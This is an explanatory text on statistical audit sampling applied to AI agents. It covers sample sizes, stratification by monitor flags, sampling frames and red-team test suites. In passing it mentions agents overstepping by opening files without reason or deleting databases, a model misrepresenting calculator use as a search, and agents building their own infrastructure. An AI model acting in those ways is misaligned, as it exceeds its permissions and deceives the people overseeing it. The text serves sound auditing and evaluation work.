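| Sample size | 0 deviations | 1 deviation | 2 deviations | 3 deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

As the first row shows, one deviation in a sample of 60 is enough to fail a control at a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. The upper limit on the deviation rate is then 7.7 per cent, or 6.4 per cent if the auditor accepts a 10 per cent risk.

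An agent can fail a test even if its observed failure rate is below the tolerable rate. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use upper limits to accept or reject AI agents whose inner workings the tester can't see, with a tolerable failure rate of 5 per cent. Under one combination of simulated sensor and movement errors, a robot failed in 4.64 per cent of episodes, but its upper limit was 5.14 per cent, so they rejected it for those conditions. They also calculated how many episodes a tester needs at 90 per cent confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. AICPA's 1983 table has the same four numbers because the arithmetic doesn't depend on what is being sampled.

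Reporting the limit is more useful than reporting only a pass or a fail, because readers can compare the limit with their own threshold, whether that is 2 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

### Why population size hardly matters

The formulas so far do not include the population size. If 1 per cent of sessions are deviations, a random session has a 1 per cent chance of being one, whether the log holds ten thousand sessions or ten billion. A sample of 299 therefore supports the same statement about the rate in either case.

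Population size affects the required sample size only when the sample is a noticeable part of the population. Each clean session the auditor removes then leaves the deviations more concentrated among the rest, so a smaller sample is enough. For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and an expected rate of 1 per cent, AICPA gives 45 items for a population of 50, 64 for 100 and 87 for 500. The sample size is 93 for populations of both 5,000 and 100,000.

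For a plan that allows no deviations, the exact correction uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Let N be the population size and M the number of deviations that would put the population exactly at the tolerable rate. The chance of a clean sample is then C(N − M, n) / C(N, n). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that this is never more than (1 − n/N)^M, which gives a convenient size that is always large enough:

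n = N × (1 − R^(1/M)), rounded up

With a tolerable rate of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, the shortcut gives a sample of 211 sessions out of 400, 259 out of 1,000, 296 out of 10,000 and 300 out of a million. The last figure is one more than the binomial formula gives, because the shortcut slightly overestimates the sample needed.

All this applies to rates. Some readers of an audit will care more about the number of deviations, which makes population size matter a great deal. To show that fewer than 100 of a million sessions are deviations, an auditor would have to read about 29,500 sessions and find no deviations. To show that fewer than 100 of ten million are, the auditor would have to read about 295,000 and again find none.

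A cleverer search can't avoid this growth if the guarantee has to hold wherever the deviations are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower bound that applies even to auditors who choose each item based on what they found in earlier ones. To conclude that there are fewer than 100 deviations in a million sessions, with a 5 per cent risk of overreliance and a 95 per cent chance of passing a flawless agent, an auditor must read at least 9,000 sessions on average.

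### The million sessions, from plan to conclusion

Suppose the auditor of the million-session agent sets a tolerable rate of 1 per cent and a risk of overreliance of 5 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is only for illustration, since it would still mean the agent oversteps in 10,000 sessions a quarter. The auditor uses an expected rate of 0.2 per cent because the company's monitoring of an earlier version found deviations in about that share of sessions.

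The AICPA's method of using the expected rate would give a sample of 473 sessions with one deviation allowed. Under that plan, an agent as good as the company says it is would have a 24 per cent chance of failing, so the auditor chooses 773 sessions with three deviations allowed. The auditor writes down the plan and the definition of a deviation before opening any of the sessions.

The auditor numbers the sessions in the log and has a computer generate 800 different random numbers. The sessions matching the first 773 numbers are the sample, and the other 27 numbers are spares. If a number matches a session outside the population, such as an empty record that the system created by mistake, the auditor replaces it with the next spare. The AICPA requires auditors to use spares in the order the computer generated them, which prevents anyone from choosing a convenient replacement.

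The auditor finds two sessions in which the agent opened files it had no reason to open. The record of tool calls for another session is missing, and the company can't recover it. Under the rule for items the auditor can't examine, that session counts as a third deviation.

Three deviations in 773 sessions is a rate of 0.39 per cent, which is the best single estimate for the whole log. The upper deviation limit is just under 1 per cent, so the agent narrowly passes. The auditor can report with 95 per cent confidence that the agent overstepped in fewer than 10,000 of the million sessions. If the company had found the missing record and it had shown no deviation, the limit would have been 0.81 per cent.

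With a fourth deviation, the limit would have been 1.18 per cent and the agent would have failed. Failing would mean that the sample can't rule out a true rate above 1 per cent at the confidence the auditor promised. It wouldn't prove that the rate is above 1 per cent, since the best estimate would be only about 0.5 per cent.

### Fixed, sequential and two-stage plans

The 773-session plan is a fixed plan, so the auditor chooses one sample size and judges the result at the end. The auditor can stop reading early if a fourth deviation turns up, because the sample has already failed and the remaining sessions can't change that result.

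A sequential plan also lets the auditor stop early when there are few deviations. AICPA's example has four steps, for a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent, a 10 per cent risk and an expected deviation rate of 0.5 per cent. The auditor first examines 50 items and accepts the control if there are no deviations. If there are one to three, the auditor examines another 51 items and accepts the control if the total is still no more than one. If it is higher, the auditor can extend the sample to 152 items in total, accepting the control with up to two deviations, and then to 203, accepting it with up to three. The auditor ends the test whenever the total reaches four deviations.

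If the true deviation rate is 0.5 per cent, AICPA calculates that the auditor will examine 65 items on average, compared with 77 under the fixed plan. But an unlucky auditor has to examine 203. Some auditors therefore stop sampling after the second step if they have found two or three deviations, and rely less on the control.

The first step has 50 items, while a fixed plan with no deviations allowed needs only 45. The extra five are needed because the later steps give more chances to pass. At a true deviation rate of exactly 5 per cent, the chances of passing at the four steps add up to just under 10 per cent, which is within the auditor's limit.

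The stated risk no longer holds if the auditor starts with a fixed plan and adds items only because the result was bad. Suppose the auditor draws 299 sessions, planning to allow no deviations at a tolerable rate of 1 per cent, and finds one. The next row of the size table allows one deviation in 473, so the auditor draws another 174 sessions and passes the agent if they are all clean. Each row has a 5 per cent risk when used alone, but this auditor has two chances to pass a bad agent, so the total risk at a true rate of 1 per cent is 7.6 per cent. For an auditor willing to continue down the column as far as 773 sessions, the risk is about 11 per cent, more than double the stated one. The AICPA therefore warns auditors not to use fixed-sample tables for sequential plans.

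An auditor can plan in advance to draw a second sample if the first is inconclusive. With a tolerable rate of 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk, one such plan starts with 340 sessions. The agent passes if there are no deviations and fails if there are two or more. If there is exactly one, the auditor draws 188 more sessions, and the agent passes only if those contain no deviations. For an agent with a true deviation rate of 0.2 per cent, this plan takes about 405 sessions on average, compared with 473 for the fixed plan that allows one deviation. The chance of wrongly failing the agent is similar, at about 26 per cent.

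AICPA is more lenient about nonstatistical samples. It suggests that an auditor who finds too many deviations might test enough additional items to reduce the risk, although relying less on the control is usually cheaper. AI auditors should be wary of this advice, because a company has a strong incentive to ask for a few hundred more sessions after it fails and won't ask for them after it passes.

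Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow auditors to adapt during the audit, provided they fix the rule for adapting in advance and have shown that it keeps the risk within its limit. They add that if somebody uses the audit's findings to improve the system under test, the old sample can't certify the new version, and the simplest remedy is to draw a fresh one. If a company patches its agent after reading the auditor's three deviations, a clean rerun of the same 773 tasks would show little more than that the patch fixes those three.

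### What the method assumes

The auditor needs a defined population and a frame that contains all of it. For new tests, this means defining the range of situations the tests are drawn from.

Auditors have to select items at random. Taking every tenth item from a random starting point often works just as well, but it can produce a very unrepresentative sample if the list has a pattern. The AICPA describes a payroll that lists construction workers in teams of ten, with the crew leader in the same place in each team. Taking every tenth name would select only crew leaders or none. Automated sessions that run on a fixed schedule could create a similar pattern in an agent's log.

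The binomial formula also assumes that the items are independent. Drawing single sessions at random from a fixed log meets this assumption, even when many sessions resemble each other, but drawing sessions in groups does not. AICPA points out that all the payment vouchers from three chosen days are a sample of three days, however many vouchers there are. New tests need similar care. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every episode and drew fresh starting conditions and errors, so that no episode affected the next.

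Finally, the grader has to give a correct yes or no for every item. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari formally assume this for their main results. If the grader catches only half of the deviations, a calculated upper limit of 1 per cent should actually be 2 per cent.

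## Choosing the population, the unit and the strata

Three deviations in 773 sessions is the same rate whether the sessions come from customers, the company's own staff or a test suite, but it describes something different in each case. Before using any table, an auditor has to decide which items to draw from, what counts as one item, and whether to divide the items into groups.

### Logs, test suites and new tests

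Of the auditor's three sources of evidence, only logs of real use directly show how often the system failed in that use. The company's test transcripts can show whether the company ran and scored its tests properly, and new tests show how the system behaves in situations the auditor invented.

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft tool that generates tests from a written specification, runs them and has a language model grade the transcripts. In their case study on deception, they crossed six behaviours with four situations and wrote five scenarios for each combination, for 120 tests in total. GPT-5.5 complied with the rules in 82 per cent of the tests. The rate was 77 per cent when the user started from a false premise and 87 per cent in the most favourable situation.

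The 82 per cent depends on the mix of situations, and the researchers chose to weight the four situations equally. If nine in ten real conversations began from a false premise and the tenth was of the most favourable kind, the same results would average 78 per cent. When a different model played the user, the rate rose above 90 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues treat the new transcripts as a new population. The rate also varied by grader, from 80 to 95 per cent across three graders reading the same 120 transcripts.

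A larger sample doesn't solve this. With 12,000 tests instead of 120, the auditor would know the compliance rate on the tests to within a percentage point but still not know the rate among customers. Fogliato and colleagues write that a claim about real traffic needs a stated target and an argument that connects the tests to it. Reweighting the four situations to match their real frequencies would be part of that argument, but the auditor would also have to show that the invented conversations resemble real ones.

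OpenAI has tried to build that connection by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and have an unreleased model write the next reply. After the release, they compare the predicted rate of each behaviour with its rate in real traffic. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the simulation underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. An auditor who relies on a simulation like this should report its past errors next to the predicted rate, because the sampling error alone would greatly understate how far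 off the prediction could be.

### Messages, sessions and users

Suppose an agent exchanges 500 messages in one session and oversteps once. The deviation rate is 0.2 per cent if the auditor counts messages and 100 per cent if the auditor counts sessions. With a tolerable rate of 1 per cent, the agent passes by message and fails by session.

Real figures also depend on the unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as did 0.01 per cent of messages. Someone who wanted a small number could quote the rate per message, which is a seventh of the rate per user. The rate per user also depends on the time window and would presumably be higher over a month.

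For an agent with access to tools, the session is usually a better unit than the message. One deleted database is a serious failure however many harmless messages surround it, and a company could halve the rate per message by making its agent send twice as many messages. But rates per session rise with the length of the task. If an agent oversteps in 0.01 per cent of messages, independently each time, it will overstep in 0.1 per cent of 10-message sessions and 4.9 per cent of 500-message sessions. An auditor comparing two agents' rates per session should use tasks of similar length.

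The auditor also has to sample the unit that the conclusion is about. If the auditor picks messages at random and then judges the whole session around each one, a 500-message session is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a 10-message session. Williams and colleagues keep the unit consistent by sampling messages, judging only the reply to each, and reporting rates per 100,000 turns.

The definition of a deviation can also distort the compliance rate. Fogliato and colleagues fail a transcript if it breaches any one of up to ten criteria. If all ten apply and the grader wrongly reports a breach 1 per cent of the time on each, nearly 10 per cent of flawless transcripts will fail, assuming independent errors. Splitting one criterion into several can therefore lower the compliance rate even if the system has not changed.

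### What the sampling frame leaves out

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Their main study excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, staff use, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, the API through which other companies build on the models, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The excluded traffic probably contains much of the agentic work that would worry an auditor most, though they ran a separate experiment on 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

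Deletion can unintentionally distort a sampling frame. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, lists retention periods as of September 2025. Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise, while Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. Suppose 20 per cent of an agent's sessions come from users whose records are deleted after 30 days. At the end of a 90-day audit period, only the last third of those sessions remains, so they make up about 8 per cent of the log store. Users who care about privacy may well use the agent differently, and the auditor's sample would underrepresent them.

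Suppose the sampling frame covers 70 per cent of sessions and the auditor shows that under 1 per cent of those are deviations. If every missing session is a deviation, the rate for the whole population could be as high as 30.7 per cent. If 5 per cent of the missing sessions are deviations, the overall rate could be up to 2.2 per cent. The auditor should at least report the share of sessions that is missing, and can then either find other evidence about those sessions or limit the conclusion to the frame.

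Like ISA 530, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to check that what the company gives them is complete. Besides comparing the index with billing records, an auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, run 50 sessions and check that each appears in the index. If all 50 do, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the index misses less than 6 per cent of sessions of that kind.

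Courts have also had to specify sampling frames, in the copyright cases that news publishers and authors brought against OpenAI. An order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* called for two simple random samples and named the table to draw from, the unit (one row, with its prompts and outputs), the country, the subscription types and the dates (14 April to 14 May 2025). An AI auditor's plan could use the same format. A separate sample in the litigation also comes from ChatGPT logs but represents a different population. It contains 20 million logs from December 2022 to November 2024 and, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, excludes temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats.

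Most outside evaluators can't get logs. The usual substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that it is not representative of ChatGPT users and that heavy users dominate it. Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, but they tested this only on OpenAI's chat models, and WildChat contains nothing like a long agent session.

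### A worked example with two groups

Suppose the company's monitor, a classifier that scores every session for risk, has flagged 10,000 of the million sessions. Deviations make up 20 per cent of the flagged sessions and 0.1 per cent of the other 990,000. The flagged group therefore contains 2,000 deviations and the unflagged group 990, for an overall rate of about 0.3 per cent. The auditor knows the sizes of the groups but not their deviation rates.

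A simple random sample of 600 sessions would contain, on average, about six flagged sessions and fewer than two deviations, and about one such sample in six would contain no deviations. *Stratification* means dividing the population into groups (strata), sampling each separately and weighting the results by group size. The PCAOB recommends it for tests of details to reduce the sample size, provided the items in each group are fairly similar. It tells auditors to project each group's results separately before adding them up.

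The auditor draws 300 sessions from each group and combines the two rates:

estimated rate = (N₁/N) × (d₁/n₁) + (N₂/N) × (d₂/n₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the groups, N is their total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions sampled, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of deviations found. A typical result would be 60 deviations among 300 sampled flagged sessions and none among 300 sampled unflagged ones. The estimated overall deviation rate is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0, or 0.2 per cent.

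Leaving out the weights would give a badly wrong rate of 10 per cent (60 deviations in 600 sessions). *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, deliberately sampled extra packages with scripts and rare flaws. Weighting reduced its rate of vulnerable packages from 38.7 per cent to 27.3 per cent.

The estimate of 0.2 per cent is also too low, because the sample missed all 990 deviations in the unflagged group. This was likely to happen, since a sample of 300 unflagged sessions will contain no deviations 74 per cent of the time. Each sampled session represents 3,300 sessions, so finding a single deviation would have raised the estimate from 2,000 deviations to 5,300, when the true number is 2,990.

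The standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between an estimate and the truth, shows where the uncertainty comes from. It is the square root of

(N₁/N)² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + (N₂/N)² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The first term is 0.00000005 and the second is 0.0000033, so the unflagged group accounts for about 98 per cent of the total. In sessions, the standard error is 231 for the flagged group, 1,807 for the unflagged group and 1,822 for both together. If the auditor went on to read all 10,000 flagged sessions, at a cost of some 800 extra hours, the combined figure would fall only from 1,822 to 1,807.

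Unflagged sessions can matter as much as the flagged ones that people usually want to read. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used two automatic detectors to find users abusing chatbots. A check of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged found four missed cases. With so few messages, the true share of missed cases among unflagged messages could be anywhere from 5.5 to 30.6 per cent, but even the low end would mean many missed cases in a large log.

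### Dividing the sample between the groups

With the same 600 sessions, the auditor could divide the sample in several ways:

| Allocation | Flagged | Unflagged | Deviations expected in the sample | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | about 6 | about 594 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Proportional to group size | 6 | 594 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Equal | 300 | 300 | 60 | 0.18 |
| Risk-weighted, by expected deviations | 401 | 199 | 80 | 0.22 |
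| By size and spread (Neyman) | 68 | 532 | 14 | 0.14 |

Risk-weighted allocation finds the most deviations because it sends the auditor to the groups where they occur. But its estimate of the overall rate is only as good as one from sampling without groups, because it leaves so few sessions for the large group.

The most precise plan is Neyman allocation, which makes each group's sample proportional to its size times its spread, √(p(1 − p)). Here this product is about 4,000 for the flagged group and 31,300 for the unflagged one. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the method to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) proves that equal allocation would be best only if the products were equal, and proportional allocation only if the spreads were equal.

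The auditor doesn't know the spreads in advance. One solution, from *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), is to read ten sessions from each group first and use the results to allocate the rest. If the ten unflagged sessions contain no deviations, a naive calculation gives a spread of zero and allocates no more reading to that group. The method avoids this by adding half a deviation to the count and one to the sample size, so zero in ten becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5 per cent. If two of the ten flagged sessions contain deviations, the final split is 22 flagged and 578 unflagged sessions, with a standard error of 0.16 points.

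The gain depends on how much the groups differ. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared allocations on a question-answering test. Equal and proportional allocation reduced the squared error to about 90 per cent of that from plain random sampling, and the approximate Neyman method reduced it to about 84 per cent. In the million-session example, Neyman allocation would reduce it to 42 per cent, because one group's failure rate is 200 times the other's.

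None of these plans gives a precise rate from 600 sessions. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 percentage points would take about 5,000 sessions with Neyman allocation and 11,900 without groups. Equal allocation needs particular care when auditors want a guaranteed upper limit, because it can give a looser limit than a plain random sample. One simple method is to calculate a separate limit for each group at half the accepted risk and add the two. With 60 deviations in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged one, this gives an overall limit of about 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A plain random sample of 600 with two deviations gives about 1.05 per cent.

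Auditors can also use the risk score directly, without forming groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and each sampled post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A small constant in the formula ensures that every post has some chance. The score never decides whether a post breaks the rules, so a score that becomes less accurate should mostly make the estimate less precise without biasing it. The same should hold for an AI auditor who has to use the company's own monitor to select transcripts.

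### Groups that make sense for AI systems

An auditor can stratify only by something the company has recorded for every session, since the group sizes go into the formula. Some plausible choices:

| Group by | Why failure rates may differ | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor score | Flagged sessions should fail far more often | The company may change the threshold during the period |
| Tool access | An agent that can run commands can do damage that a chatbot can't | Permissions can change within a session |
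| Deployment type | The public app, the API and internal use have different users and safeguards | The company may keep no logs for some customers |
| Task length | Each extra step is another chance to fail | A failing agent may get stuck, which itself makes the session long |
| Language | Safety training and monitors may work less well in some languages | Sessions in small languages may be too few for a useful rate |
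| Model version | An update can change behaviour overnight | Two versions may run side by side |

Auditors could also stratify by subject matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or undermine their own judgement. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the traffic and carried minimal risk of this kind, while the high-risk subjects together made up a smaller share. Auditors who drew a simple random sample would spend much of their reading time on code.

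An auditor can't stratify by every variable at once. Three deployment types, two levels of tool access, five languages, three task lengths, two model versions and two monitor results make 360 groups, so 600 sessions would give fewer than two each. Monitor score should probably come first, because it should track failures most closely. The choice of other variables depends on which groups readers need separate rates for. In audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, Sekwenz and colleagues stress regional and linguistic factors, particularly for risks to elections. An auditor who wants to report on Polish sessions has to draw enough of them for a separate conclusion, even if that makes the estimate of the overall rate slightly less precise.

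### What targeted selection can prove

An auditor doesn't need a random sample to prove that a behaviour exists. If the auditor searches the logs for sessions in which the agent touched a password file and finds one where it had no legitimate reason to, that transcript is enough. For very rare and severe failures, targeted searches and tests may be the only practical method. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

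The auditor still cannot estimate a rate from the search, and the PCAOB warns that results from items picked as suspicious "cannot be projected to the entire population". A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that no cases exist, unless the auditor knows what share of real cases it would have caught.

Hard, hand-picked tests have the same limit. On more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 92 per cent compliance and the previous version at 27 per cent, but warned that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. Such tests may also be poor at predicting the direction of change. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly in seven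 cases, about the result expected by chance, while the simulation from random traffic was right in 12. The sample is small and OpenAI was evaluating its own method, but the gap is large.

The difference between the two kinds of selection also came up in the copyright litigation. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million chat logs and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but in January 2026 a district judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample (National Law Review, 2026). The matching conversations might have been enough to show that ChatGPT reproduced articles, but the publishers also needed the rest of the sample to work out how often it did so.

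An auditor can combine targeted and random sampling in one audit by keeping the two parts separate. Suppose the auditor first reads 500 sessions in which the agent accessed credentials and finds 40 deviations. The auditor then draws 773 sessions at random from the remaining 999,500 and finds three. The estimated total is 40 + 999,500 × 3/773, or about 3,900 deviations. Only the three from the random sample are scaled up, each representing about 1,300 deviations. The auditor can describe the 40 cases in detail and report, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate in the rest of the log is below 1 per cent.

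Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used this design to check a language model's reading of company filings. He had 200 passages annotated from a sample that deliberately over-represented certain kinds, and gave each a weight of one. He weighted 800 random passages to represent the other 26,079. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running chats with AI, separates 1,227 messages drawn without regard to content from 373 found by a search, and uses only the first set for rates. It notes that a figure pooled from both sets would describe neither set.

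When a language model does the reading, the random part of the sample can be very large. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, looked for mentions of pregnancy in five million Texas police crash reports. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a language model read them all and confirmed 5,333. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample of its answers. The corrected total was 5,467, with a 95 per cent interval of 5,306 to 5,577, so the keyword search had missed very little.

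## Rare failures, related transcripts and systems that adapt to the test

A tolerable rate of 1 per cent may be fine when the failure is opening an irrelevant file, but it is too high when the failure is helping a user make a weapon. For failures that serious, an auditor may want to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 or lower. The sample-size formula still works at such low rates, but it requires very large samples, and several of its assumptions become harder to defend.

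### What a clean result rules out

If n independent tests show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It rearranges the rough rule for sample sizes (3 divided by the tolerable rate) and works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to the public test suites that developers use to check models for harmful answers. A *false certification* occurs when a model with a given harm rate p gets through a whole suite of n requests without one harmful answer. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n:

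| Suite | Requests | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

The harm rates are assumptions, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the table compares the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, all four suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5 per cent, and Kaur argues against critics who dismiss such suites as worthless. At 0.1 per cent, a developer would need 2,995 requests to stay within the same limit, more than any of the eight suites Kaur examined contains.

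Kaur's two theorems concern how far a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Suppose the auditor thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent. After 520 requests with no harmful result, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it falls only to about 44 per cent.

In general, let N be the most tests the auditor can run, τ the factor by which a clean result should multiply the odds of the higher rate, and r the lower rate as a fraction of the higher one. There is a boundary at approximately

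p_min = −ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r))

An auditor can run enough tests for clean results to lower the odds by the desired amount if the higher rate is above this boundary (the first theorem), but not if it is below (the second theorem). For an auditor who can run 100,000 tests and wants to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 when r is one half.

The theorems hold, but they are one inequality solved in two directions, and Kaur claims no mathematical novelty. The boundary of what is impossible also depends on N. An auditor who has a language model grade a million sessions lowers the boundary tenfold, though at such low failure rates the model's grading mistakes could easily outnumber the real failures. The auditor could also count a more common event, such as borderline answers, but the test would then be more informative only about that event.

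Kaur also calculates that, at a 1 per cent harm rate, a clean result on 520 requests is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would give about five harmful answers to 520 requests. The calculation therefore does not show that a clean result can outweigh a failure.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials than a fixed list can. In Kaur's illustration, a team can get harmful output from nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten acceptable ones. If the team fails on a new model, that one failure is about as much evidence that the model is acceptable as 4,400 clean requests at a 0.1 per cent rate. To measure the team's success rate on unsafe models, an auditor would have to test the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and few laboratories report such a figure. The auditor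 also has to count an expert's hundred attempts as one trial if each is based on the last.

Most suites also put each request to the model only once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

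The higher figures count requests, so the share of harmful answers could still be tiny. They also depend heavily on the automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would produce a figure of 63 per cent even for a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even so, one safe answer per request is weak evidence that a product is safe when thousands of people may ask it the same thing.

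### Transcripts that share a template

Test suites often contain many variants of a few scenarios. An agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well, so each extra variant adds less information than an unrelated test would.

To see how much less, score each test 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the failure rate is p, each score has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two scores from the same template. The total score from m tests of one template then has variance

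m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second term on the left comes from the pairs of related tests. Independent tests would have only the first term, so correlation between related tests multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This multiplier is called the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

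Suppose an auditor runs 300 tests, ten from each of 30 templates, and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 transcripts carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If none of them shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.6 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if all 300 were independent.

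The 3.6 per cent is approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean result. Kaur calls the shortcut a heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate. Here, that model gives a limit of about 2.3 per cent. Under either method, the auditor can't claim a limit as low as 1 per cent.

Writing more variants of each template helps little. With 30 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between variants of the same template, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100, however many variants the auditor adds. Spreading the same 300 tests over 100 templates would raise it from 81 to about 188. If the auditor instead draws individual sessions at random from a log, no such correction is needed.

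The assumed correlation of 0.3 is within the range found in two studies. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four language models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, come from a set of rules, with about 45 per rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9, so the whole test had an effective sample size of roughly 130. Correcting for this widened the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

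Neither study measured safety failures, so it would be better to estimate the correlation from the audit itself. But if no test fails, the auditor can't do that and has to assume a cautious value.

The paper that cites Kish suggests using the average number of tests per template, which is reasonable if the templates are similar in size. But suppose one template supplies 271 of the 300 transcripts and 29 others supply one each. The average is still about ten, but the design effect calculated from the actual sizes is about 74, and the effective sample size is only four.

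The same arithmetic applies to repeated grading. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Rerunning the same grader is therefore a poor substitute for adding a different grader.

### Failures that need several steps

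Some dangerous tasks, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, take many steps, so complete successes may be too rare to observe. Evaluators sometimes divide such a task into milestones, start the agent just before each one and check whether the agent reaches it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record with no successes, which it calls a *clean sheet*, shows about an agent that can keep trying.

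The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose an agent has to pass four milestones, has a 10 per cent chance of passing a milestone on each try, and gets 20 tries in total. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is below 0.2 per cent. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 13 per cent.

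Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in one task. They calculated how many attempts such a model could have before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. If failure erases all progress, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress, the limit is only 10.

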